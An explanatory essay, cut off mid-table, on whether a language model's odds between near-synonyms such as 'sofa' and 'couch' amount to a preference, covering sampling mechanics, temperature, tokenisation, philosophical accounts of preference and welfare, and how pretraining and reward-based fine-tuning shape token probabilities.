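# Whether a Language Model's Choice of Wording Reflects a Preference, and What Its Token Probabilities Reveal

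## How a language model arrives at a wording

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots write their answers by repeating this step hundreds or thousands of times. Most thoughts can be worded in more than one way, so the probabilities usually cover several wordings, and chance partly determines which one the reader sees. People nevertheless speak of a model "choosing" its words, and some researchers treat the probabilities as evidence of what a model knows or prefers.

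Suppose a model has produced "The cat was asleep on the" and will next add either "sofa" or "couch". The two endings are near-equivalent paraphrases, which are different wordings that have the same meaning and serve the purpose about equally well. In this example, the network gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 and "couch" 0.4. These numbers are invented and leave out every other word for now.

### From scores to a word

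The network handles text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but that this is less true of other languages. In their example, the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. We will treat "sofa" and "couch" as single tokens for now.

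For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The resulting probabilities are the next-token distribution. In a toy example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin turn logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

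Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), whether the logits for "sofa" and "couch" are 0.405 and 0 or 10.405 and 10. The blog post *What does a language model model?* argues that training dictates what the next-token probabilities should be but does not fully determine the size of the logits. The post suggests that the sizes may still carry some trace of how familiar the preceding text is, but leaves this as an open question.

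A decoding rule then uses the probabilities to choose one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always chooses the most likely token, which here is "sofa". Text made this way tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin report that for most tasks people prefer text produced by sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A program might generate a random number between 0 and 1 and output "sofa" if it is below 0.6 and "couch" otherwise. But the vocabulary contains many odd tokens, and although each is very improbable, plain sampling picks one of them often enough to spoil sentences.

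### Temperature

One remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ, which divides every logit before softmax. Lowering τ makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. With two tokens, setting τ = 0.5 doubles the logit gap from 0.405 to 0.811. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5² = 2.25, and the probability of "sofa" becomes 2.25/3.25, or about 69 per cent. In general, the odds are 1.5 raised to the power 1/τ.

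| Temperature | "sofa" | "couch" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.12 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Entropy, shown in the last column, measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability. For two outcomes, it reaches its maximum of one bit when each has a probability of 50%.

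As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1, however small its lead. At temperature zero, a model that gives "sofa" a probability of 51 per cent and one that gives it 99 per cent both produce "sofa" every time, so repeated sampling shows which word is ahead but not by how much. The numbers in the table come from a single set of logits, and whoever runs the model sets the temperature. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) say in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p sampling, discard unlikely words before one is chosen. A probability quoted without its settings is therefore ambiguous, and the natural reference point is temperature 1 with nothing discarded.

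### The probability of a whole sentence

A sentence gets its probability one token at a time. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the standard rule:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Herbold and Lemmerich picture this as a tree in which each branch has the probability of one more token, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of the text at its end. The sentences about the cat share every branch up to the last word. If a full stop is equally likely after "sofa" and after "couch", the ratio between the probabilities of the whole sentences is the same as the ratio for the two words, 1.5. If the differing word came mid-sentence, every later factor could differ too, because the network would be continuing from a different text.

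The factors are all at most one, so each added token lowers a text's probability or leaves it unchanged. Ten tokens at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.107, and twenty to about 0.012. The longer text is about nine times less probable, although each of its tokens is just as predictable. A long sentence can still be more probable than a short one if its words are predictable and the short one's are not. Comparing "The cat was asleep on the sofa" with a wordier paraphrase by raw probability thus partly compares their lengths. Averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens corrects for this, but the result then depends on how many tokens the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) divides the text into.

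Splitting a word into tokens also has less obvious effects. Suppose the vocabulary holds "couch" as one token but splits "sofa" into "so" and "fa". With a few rival continuations allowed again, suppose the network gives "couch" 0.36 and "so" 0.60, then gives "fa" 0.90 after "so". The probability of "sofa" is the product, 0.54, so the odds in its favour over "couch" are still 60 to 40. At temperature 0.5, those odds would become 69 to 31 if both words were single tokens. Because "sofa" is split, they become about 73 to 27, assuming a single rival to "fa" holds the remaining 0.10. Temperature acts on each token separately, so it first increases the lead of "so" over "couch", starting from 0.60 against 0.36, and then increases the lead of "fa" over its rival.

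Unlike in that example, a string of characters in a trained model can have a different probability at temperature 1 depending on whether it is a single token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect. The common algorithms for building a vocabulary rank candidate pieces of text and keep a fixed number from the top, such as 32,000. Pieces just above and just below the cut-off are alike in most respects, so a jump in probability there estimates the effect of being included in the vocabulary. Being a single token multiplied a string's probability by up to 17 in small models and by about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Lesci and colleagues also prove that there would be no effect in a perfect model, one that matched the distribution of its training text exactly.

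A factor of 2.7 is more than enough to reverse a lead of 60 to 40. But it is an average over pieces near the cut-off, in models far smaller than those behind today's assistants, and the effect was weaker in the larger models tested. Both "sofa" and "couch" are common enough that a large vocabulary may well hold each as one token. The finding is a reason to check the tokeniser before interpreting a modest difference between two words, but it can't be used to correct the numbers.

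The same string can usually be split into tokens in many ways ("sofa", "so" + "fa", four single letters), and its exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these splittings. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which makes it impractical for all but short strings. In practice, the standard splitting alone usually gives a close estimate. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum by sampling and found that using only the standard splitting changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, with larger gaps for text with many long, complex words.

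The other complication is that many tokenisers, including those of the GPT models, mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The token "sofa" may be the whole word or the start of "sofas", and its probability covers both cases. Only the next token shows which it is. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) shows how to correct for this and lists several published studies of language processing that made errors because they did not.

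### Distribution, draw and text

"The model chose *sofa*" can refer to three things: the probability distribution, which favoured "sofa" 60 to 40; the random draw that selected "sofa"; or the resulting sentence. These have different causes, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

The network's weights and the context together determine the distribution. The weights are the parameters the network acquired in training, and the context is everything in the passage so far, including instructions the user may never see. Developers first train a network only to predict text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For this stage, Jurafsky and Martin list training on instructions with suitable responses, on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers.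 Each stage changes the weights, so a base model and the assistant built from it can give different odds on the same two words.

The draw comes from a random number generator outside the network. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the network and the sampler as separate functions. The network maps the text so far to a probability distribution, and the sampler maps that distribution and a set of noise values to a token. One way to build the sampler is the Gumbel-Max method, which takes the logarithm of each token's probability (−0.51 for "sofa", −0.92 for "couch"), adds to each a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and outputs the token with the largest total. "Couch" is chosen when its noise exceeds that of "sofa" by more than 0.405, which happens exactly 40 per cent of the time.

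Because the noise is separate, it can be saved and reused. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records the noise, changes the model's input and replays the same noise on the new logits. For text that already exists, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that could have produced it. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for its favourite colour and answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the same noise is replayed, the answer continues with the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, the reply may instead thank the user and ask for their favourite colour. Both the preference a model appears to state and the way it states it can therefore depend on noise that is independent of the network.

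Replaying the noise also distinguishes a change in the distribution from a change in the random draw. Suppose a new prompt moves the odds of "sofa" over "couch" from 60–40 to 70–30. With the Gumbel-Max method and the same noise, a "sofa" stays a "sofa", because its chance relative to "couch" has risen. If "sofa" became "couch" under the same noise, the new prompt must have raised the odds of "couch" relative to "sofa".

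Weights and context fix the distribution only up to rounding error. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, and the order of addition affects the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the effect on shared servers to the number of requests the server processes together. That number varies with traffic and changes the order of addition, so the same prompt can yield different text even at temperature zero. Such tiny differences presumably decide the outcome when two words are nearly tied.

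A reader usually sees only the text, which does not show how probable each word was. "Sofa" looks the same whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. The network receives each drawn token as part of the context for the next step, so a word chosen by chance can influence the wording of the rest of the passage. If a story says that a cat fell asleep on a "sofa", the model will probably use "sofa" again, rather than "couch", when the cat wakes up.

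Probability spread over different wordings is also distinct from probability spread over different answers. Through random sampling, a model asked for the capital of Scotland can produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or, as Herbold and Lemmerich point out, "Glasgow". Ordinary entropy does not distinguish the harmless change in wording from the wrong answer. Semantic entropy does, because it is computed after grouping wordings that mean the same thing.

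Knowing that the model gives "sofa" a probability of 60 per cent and "couch" 40 per cent leaves three questions open. The first is whether more probable text tends to be text that a competent judge, or the model itself when asked, would rate as better. The second is whether a sharper distribution, such as 99 to 1, comes from knowledge or from habit. The third is what the appearance of "sofa" in a finished sentence shows about the model, if two draws in five would have given "couch".

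## What would make a tendency a preference

The network's 60 to 40 lean towards "sofa" is a tendency. A loaded die also has a tendency, but nobody thinks it prefers to land on six. Philosophers and economists disagree about what else a tendency needs to count as a preference, and they developed their answers mostly with people in mind.

### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing as an act "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the options. People pick when they have no such preference among the options. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a guest offered a candy from a bowl of identical-looking ones. The guest would rather have a candy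 than none, but has no reason to take any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit adds that people can also pick when the stakes are high, if their reasons don't favor one option over the others.

According to *The Concept of Picking*, someone who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The guest's hand might go to the nearest candy. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists randomizing, such as tossing a coin, separately from picking, deferring and judging. But a coin toss depends on a pick, because someone has to decide which candy goes with heads.

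Random sampling of a word is no evidence that the language model was indifferent between the alternatives. A guest who finds no reason to favour either of two candies may toss a coin, but a model's sampler makes a random draw at every token, even when the network gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.99 and "Glasgow" 0.01.

Split odds between two wordings don't establish that a language model is indifferent between them. *Why Be Random?* describes a familiar Bayesian view that a rational agent may randomize only between options that look equally attractive. If "sofa" is worth 10 to the agent and "couch" 9, a 60–40 mixture is worth 9.6, which is less than choosing "sofa" for certain. By this reasoning, a 60–40 split would show indifference, but so would a 99–1 split on the capital of Scotland, which is absurd. The reasoning fails because it treats the distribution as a plan that an agent has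 settled on, when the network first acquired its odds by learning to predict text. In economists' random-utility models, odds reflect differences in value blurred by noise, but applying those models here would assume that the odds come from valuing in the first place.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that sampling adds variation but not choice or authorship. That seems right about the draw, since the random number comes from outside the network. But Keshet is concerned with moral responsibility, which requires an agent who can own an action and answer for it. Preference plausibly requires less, since a cat can prefer one cushion to another without being morally responsible for anything. The network does produce the probabilities used in the draw, so a preference could still underlie them.

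People also have unexplained tendencies. *Act of Choice*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which subjects judged the right-most of several identical objects to be the best. The notes suggest that the subjects simply tended to take the right-most object, then inferred from having taken it that it must be the best. If so, they had a stable tendency and a sincere belief about quality, even though the objects did not differ in quality. A model that explains why it wrote "sofa" may likewise be producing a reason after the fact.

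### Indifference and incomparability

Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher by a small margin. (This differs from what economists call "weak preference", which means "at least as good as".) Someone who is indifferent values the two equally. A person can also find neither option better without valuing them equally, and many philosophers call such options incomparable. The usual example is a choice between careers, such as a graduate who has strong reasons to go into law and strong reasons to go into music. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) describes such hard cases as ones in which the reasons run out when weighed against one another.

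The small-improvement test, which Ruth Chang and other philosophers have developed, separates indifference from incomparability. Raise the salary in law by £500 a year. The graduate prefers the improved legal career to the original one. If she had valued law and music equally, she should now prefer law to music:

$$\text{if } A^+ \succ A \text{ and } A \sim B, \text{ then } A^+ \succ B$$

Here ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as". Most people in the graduate's position would still be torn after the raise, so they can't have valued the careers equally before it. Philosophers disagree about which relation does hold. Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Others reply that the graduate is just uncertain. One career may be much better for her, and if she can't tell which, £500 is too little to settle the matter.

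To run the test on "sofa" and "couch", we need an improvement that a reader would notice but barely care about. Suppose the user wants a caption for a photograph and the couch in it is blue, so that "on the blue couch" is slightly more useful than "on the couch". Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences won't work. For texts that follow the same prompt, the ratios always multiply:

$$\frac{p(\text{sofa})}{p(\text{blue couch})} = \frac{p(\text{sofa})}{p(\text{couch})} \times \frac{p(\text{couch})}{p(\text{blue couch})}$$

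Improving the plain caption changes its probability relative to the "sofa" caption by the same factor as it changes the caption's own probability. Given any two probabilities, either one is higher or they are equal, so they could never show that two wordings are incomparable. The improved caption could also become less probable merely because it is longer.

A fairer version shows the model two captions, asks which one to use, and reverses their order in half the trials. Each pair is a separate prompt, so the ratios need not be consistent with one another. Suppose the model chooses the blue couch over the plain couch in 75 per cent of trials, or odds of 3 to 1. The table shows what to expect next. All the figures are invented, and the first three rows assume that the effects of value and habit add up on the logit scale.

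| What lies behind the odds | "sofa" v. "couch" | "sofa" v. "blue couch" |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference for "sofa" | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Equal value and no habit | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| Equal value and a habit of writing "sofa" | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Incomparability | 60–40 | about 60–40 |

In the first and third rows, dividing the odds of 1.5 in favour of "sofa" by 3 gives 0.5, or a 33–67 split. Strictly, indifference means that any improvement to one option settles the choice, but in a noisy chooser it only shifts the odds. If the odds hardly moved, that would suggest that the captions are incomparable or that the chooser is uncertain which is better. Either would be surprising for two such similar words, but more likely for a blunt and a gentle way of giving bad news.

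The rows for a slight preference and for a habit are identical. The test can show that the model compares both captions on one scale, but not whether the initial 0.405 on that scale reflects value or habit. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. The model would then choose "sofa" over every improved "couch" caption whose odds over the plain "couch" caption were below 1.5, so a habit could look like a preference strong enough to justify a small loss of quality. Telling the two apart requires evidence besides the odds, and accounts of preference differ on what that evidence would be.

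### Rival accounts of preference

The most permissive account is the revealed-preference view from economics, which holds that to prefer an option is to take it reliably when the alternative is available. If the chooser is random, the preferred option is naturally the one it takes more than half the time. The lean towards "sofa" then counts as a preference if it is stable across prompts.

The loaded die meets this standard too. It would still qualify if we also required preferences to be consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If six is the most likely face, followed by two and then one, six is also more likely than one among throws that land on either. Raw token probabilities meet the requirement for the same reason. A defender does better to give up any claim about minds and treat "preference" as a compact description of behaviour. This use is coherent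 and often helps with prediction, but calling this particular 60-to-40 tendency a preference then adds no information to the ratio.

Dispositional accounts require more. On the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held theory of desire, only dispositions to act are essential to desire. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. Such a disposition normally includes several ways of reaching the same end, so if the kettle is broken, Nora boils water in a pan. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses "wants" in a similar sense, for a system that reliably steers towards an outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts.

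The model leans towards "sofa", but once it has sampled "couch", it tends to keep using that word and shows no sign of returning to "sofa". This is only modest evidence against a preference, because a careful writer who preferred "sofa" would also stay with "couch" for consistency. A better test would make the model work for the option it supposedly prefers. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that experiments with paired options give a model no chance to do this, and proposes telling the model that an outcome will follow if it performs well on a task.

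Habits are awkward for dispositional accounts of preference. In his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin imagines a person who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. That person has a disposition to turn left but need not see anything good about the left-hand road. A dispositionalist can reply that the person isn't trying to get anywhere and wouldn't look for another way round if the left turn were blocked. This is a good reply, but it rules out the lean towards "sofa" as a preference too.

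There is some reason to expect habits of this kind in a base model. *instrumentality makes agents agenty* contrasts a text predictor, which is graded immediately on every prediction, with a game-playing system that must take thousands of steps before it earns any reward. Only the game player needs to learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin has defended a related view (abstract on PhilPeople) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. Post-training on long tasks makes an assistant more like the game player, though it is hard to see why an assistant would learn to take steps in order to use a particular synonym.

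Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that a good interpretation has to be accurate, powerful and tractable. A preference for "sofa" that predicts only a 60 per cent rate of "sofa" has no predictive power beyond that rate. A preference for British usage would be more powerful, because it would also predict "lorry" over "truck", "autumn" over "fall", and unprompted changes to American drafts. If the model showed all of these tendencies, attributing that one preference would replace a long list of separate probabilities.

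Interpretationists can deny that the die has preferences, because its shape and weight predict its behaviour better than attributing wants to it would. A giant lookup table is a harder case, because it could reproduce the whole British pattern with nothing inside it that resembles a preference. Interpretationists can accept that the table has preferences, since the pattern is what matters to them, but many people find this hard to believe. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) applies both interpretationism and its representationalist rival to language models. It concludes that models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

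Representationalists look for an internal state that functions as a preference. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a state an evaluative representation if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A model may represent an ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. They set three conditions: the state predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, it changes when the model's evaluation changes, and changing it alone changes what the model chooses. They report finding such a state for choices between tasks. A 60 to 40 lean towards "sofa" is not enough to infer one, because the word may have the higher logit only because it is common in sentences about cats.

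If we apply these conditions loosely, though, the logits themselves meet them. The gap between two logits predicts which word will appear, changes whenever the odds change, and alters the output if someone edits it. To rule this out, we have to require that the state come before the choice in the computation and carry something beyond a description of the text. Butlin's slides make a similar point about networks that output a value for each possible action. Those values come at the end of the evaluation and do not feed into further thought, so Butlin likens them to feelings of motivation rather than to experiences of something as good or bad. Next-token logits also come at the end of the computation. The required state can be simple, as long as it accounts for the difference between favouring a word and being used to it. The requirement therefore need not exclude animals with very simple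 nervous systems, which might have preferences.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, takes a more permissive view of language agents, which are systems built on a language model that store their beliefs, plans and goals as written text. It concludes that a wide range of theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. On a representational theory, the agent's written sentences are its representations, so its language of thought is English. Butlin replies, in another abstract, that it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they select outputs by querying a language model. Even if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, their argument covers only goals the agent has written down, and an agent is unlikely to have written down that it prefers "sofa".

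Keshet's conditions for agency are stricter than any of these. A thermometer reading of 22°C represents the temperature only to the people who read it, and Keshet holds that a model's outputs likewise have meaning only for its users. If a preference also had to mean something to the system itself, no measurement of odds could establish one, even if the odds were 99 to 1 for one wording.

### Whose preference it would be

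Even if a tendency expresses a preference, that preference may not be the model's. A base model learns its probabilities from people's writing. Suppose 60 per cent of the writers in its training text always say "sofa" and 40 per cent always say "couch". A model that predicts these writers well will give "sofa" a probability of 0.6, although every writer has a firm preference. The number then reflects uncertainty about who is writing, much as a pollster can be 60 per cent sure how a stranger will vote without favouring either party.

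The probability of "sofa" at the second mention gives a partial check. If 60% of writers always use "sofa" and the rest always use another word, the probability should rise from 0.6 to nearly 1 once "sofa" has appeared in the passage. If each writer instead uses "sofa" 60% of the time, it should stay near 0.6. A rise would not prove that the writers had preferences, because repeating a word is also good style, but it would show that the first 0.6 was a poor measure of how strongly anyone favoured the word.

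The essay "Simulators" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, and a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues on role play apply a similar idea to characters. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, a model can play a wide range of characters, which are short-lived products of the role play. If a character says it prefers "sofa", the network need not share that preference, just as an actor playing Hamlet need not share Hamlet's. On a more recent view, post-training and the instructions in the prompt shape one particular persona, a helpful assistant, and by default the model predicts what that assistant would say. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out a version of this view in 2026 as the persona selection model. The assistant recurs across millions of conversations, so it is a better candidate for having preferences than a character who appears once.

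Changing the persona would help show whether the lean belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. If the model split 60–40 between "sofa" and "couch" both as a London butler and as a Texan teenager, the lean would look like a property of the network or its training text. If the butler said "sofa" and the teenager said "couch", the lean would belong to the characters. Gilg and colleagues found that preferences between tasks shift with the persona, and they saw no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the personas. However, they tested choices of task, and wording could well vary less between personas.

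Beckmann and Butlin also ask which entity would have a mind, if any does. The model itself is an abstract function, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no one set of desires fits it. They favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, and also propose two candidates that involve personas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that each new token draws on stored results from all earlier positions. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links. If the virtual instance is the right subject, the 60 per cent is harder to interpret. A single conversation might contain the word once, and the frequency appears only across many conversations, each of which would have a different subject.

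### When a preference would matter morally

A preference matters morally if satisfying or frustrating it makes someone better or worse off. According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a life goes well, roughly, to the extent that its subject gets what it wants, so measuring preferences is a natural way to study welfare. To study welfare in models, Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behavior in a virtual environment and their choice of conversation topics.

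Few defenders of these theories count every desire. Some count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. If an assistant prefers "sofa" because it wants to be clear, the desire that counts is the one for clarity, which "couch" satisfies about equally well. Many also exclude certain compulsions, since otherwise giving in to them would add to a person's welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* examines how to distinguish genuine desires from such compulsions. If genuine desires had to be connected to conscious experience, systems without consciousness could have no welfare of this kind. The paper favours two other theories of genuine desire, under which an AI system that can have desires at all can have genuine ones. Even so, a verbal habit looks more like a tic than a genuine desire.

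Whether consciousness is necessary is a separate dispute. Butlin's slides describe sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for moral standing and possibly necessary. Some philosophers argue that satisfying a desire can benefit a subject with no capacity for consciousness, though one of them warns that the conditions are much stricter than others have supposed. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, argued that models built like Google's chatbot LaMDA cannot be conscious. Their argument rests on integrated information theory, one of several competing accounts of consciousness, so it is conclusive only for those who accept that theory.

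Coherence is a further condition. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a subject of welfare needs broadly consistent preferences, and conclude that personas are more likely to qualify than models. A tendency to favor one synonym over another has almost no related choices to be consistent with. A persona that avoided abusive conversations in many settings, and gave up something to do so, would have a much stronger claim to having a preference.

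Suppose, generously, that a conscious assistant slightly wants to write "sofa" for its own sake, and gives the word a probability of 60%. Sampling at temperature 1 would frustrate that desire in two out of five replies, and an operator could satisfy it every time by lowering the temperature to zero. The loss in each reply would be tiny, but a widely used assistant might write about sofas a billion times, so the total could matter. This holds only if each loss is greater than zero, which we can't infer from the odds, because a habit the assistant didn't care about would produce the same odds.

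## What training makes the probabilities mean

The odds a model gives "sofa" versus "couch" don't show whether it values one word more or is merely used to it. The training that produced those odds gives a better clue. Each stage adjusts the network's weights to improve a particular score, and we can work out which probabilities would do best on each score.

### Learning from what people wrote

When developers train a base model, a program looks up the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next in the text, and charges a loss equal to minus its logarithm. Suppose that in some context 60 per cent of writers continue with "sofa" and 40 per cent with "couch". If the network gives "sofa" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

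$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where 0.6/*q* equals 0.4/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.6. The loss is 0.67 at that point, 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.99. A network that gave "sofa" 0.99 because it was the better word would incur a large loss every time a writer used "couch". A word's quality affects the loss only through its effect on what people wrote. A base model's odds between two synonyms are therefore an estimate of their relative usage in that kind of context.

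Wagner and Abend reach the same conclusion about strings that describe a single event, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads". Unless the context restricts the choice in some other way, the odds between them should reflect how often people use each. Frequency of use is a poor guide to facts as well as to quality. Wagner and Abend cite Paik and colleagues, who found that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

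Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on a smaller collection of instructions and suitable responses. The probabilities still estimate usage, now that of whoever wrote the responses. If those writers used "couch" nine times in ten, the odds move towards nine to one in its favour, even though nobody compared it with the alternative. Supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow the range of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can end up less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

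A small part of the post-training data can give a model a noticeable habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's repeated stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A reader of the model's fiction might have taken the pattern for a preference.

### Matching text, giving an answer, estimating a chance

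In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse three tasks that call for different probabilities. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time (the figure is invented).

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model that matches text should produce "heads" as often as people write it in sentences about the toss, perhaps 80 per cent of the time if writers favour that word. A model that has to guess an unseen toss should answer "heads" every time, because it would then be right 70 per cent of the time. If it answered "heads" only 70 per cent of the time, it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A model that estimates the chance of heads should report 70 per cent. Wagner and Abend recommend getting that estimate by having the model write the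 number in its answer, which they call second-order prediction.

| Task | The coin | "Sofa" and "couch", equally good, used 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the text | "heads" as often as writers say it | 60–40 |
| Give the best answer | "heads" every time | any split |
| Estimate the chance | report 70% | no event to estimate |

The paraphrase column extends their argument to ties between equally good answers. A model scored only on answer quality loses nothing by always giving the first, always giving the second or alternating, so something other than that score must determine the odds between near-equivalent paraphrases.

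The wording of a prompt can also change the task. Wagner and Abend compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a question asking which word is most likely to follow it. If "are" follows the fragment in 80 per cent of texts, a good text model gives it a probability of 0.8. When asked the question, the same model should answer "are" almost every time, because that is the correct answer. Some earlier research treated this difference as an inconsistency. By the same reasoning, a model could split 60–40 between "sofa" and "couch" in a story and 99–1 when someone asks which word is more common, without valuing either word differently.

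It also matters whether a question is about opinion or fact. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that says the Earth is flat in 10 per cent of its replies because 10 per cent of a surveyed population believes it. Anyone who gets one of those replies sees a confident error. The 10 per cent reflects how many people hold the belief, not the chance that it is true or how strongly anyone holds it.

All of this assumes that a model has fully met its training objective, and real models fall short. In reward-based training, developers also usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so the training combines two objectives.

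### Reward and the pull of the earlier model

In the usual form of training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their verdicts. The training program then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to its earlier self, which researchers call the reference model. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

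Here π(*y*) is the new probability of answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) is its old probability and *r*(*y*) is its reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the best distribution, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. Adding a sliver to answer *y* changes the objective at a rate of *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(*y*) gives

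$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of reward over β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) built a widely used training method on this result, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out.

For two answers to the same prompt, *Z* cancels:

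$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model learned from mostly British text and gives "sofa" three times the probability of "couch". Raters see no difference between the two, so the rewards are equal and the odds are still 3 to 1 after training to the optimum.

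For the two words to be equally likely, the reward for "couch" would have to exceed the reward for "sofa" by β ln 3, or about 1.1β. The table gives other cases, counting only these two words.

| Which word earned more reward | New odds, "sofa" to "couch" | Split |
|---|---|---|
| "sofa", by 1.10β | 9 to 1 | 90–10 |
| neither | 3 to 1 | 75–25 |
| "couch", by 0.69β | 1.5 to 1 | 60–40 |
| "couch", by 1.10β | 1 to 1 | 50–50 |
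| "couch", by 2.20β | 1 to 3 | 25–75 |

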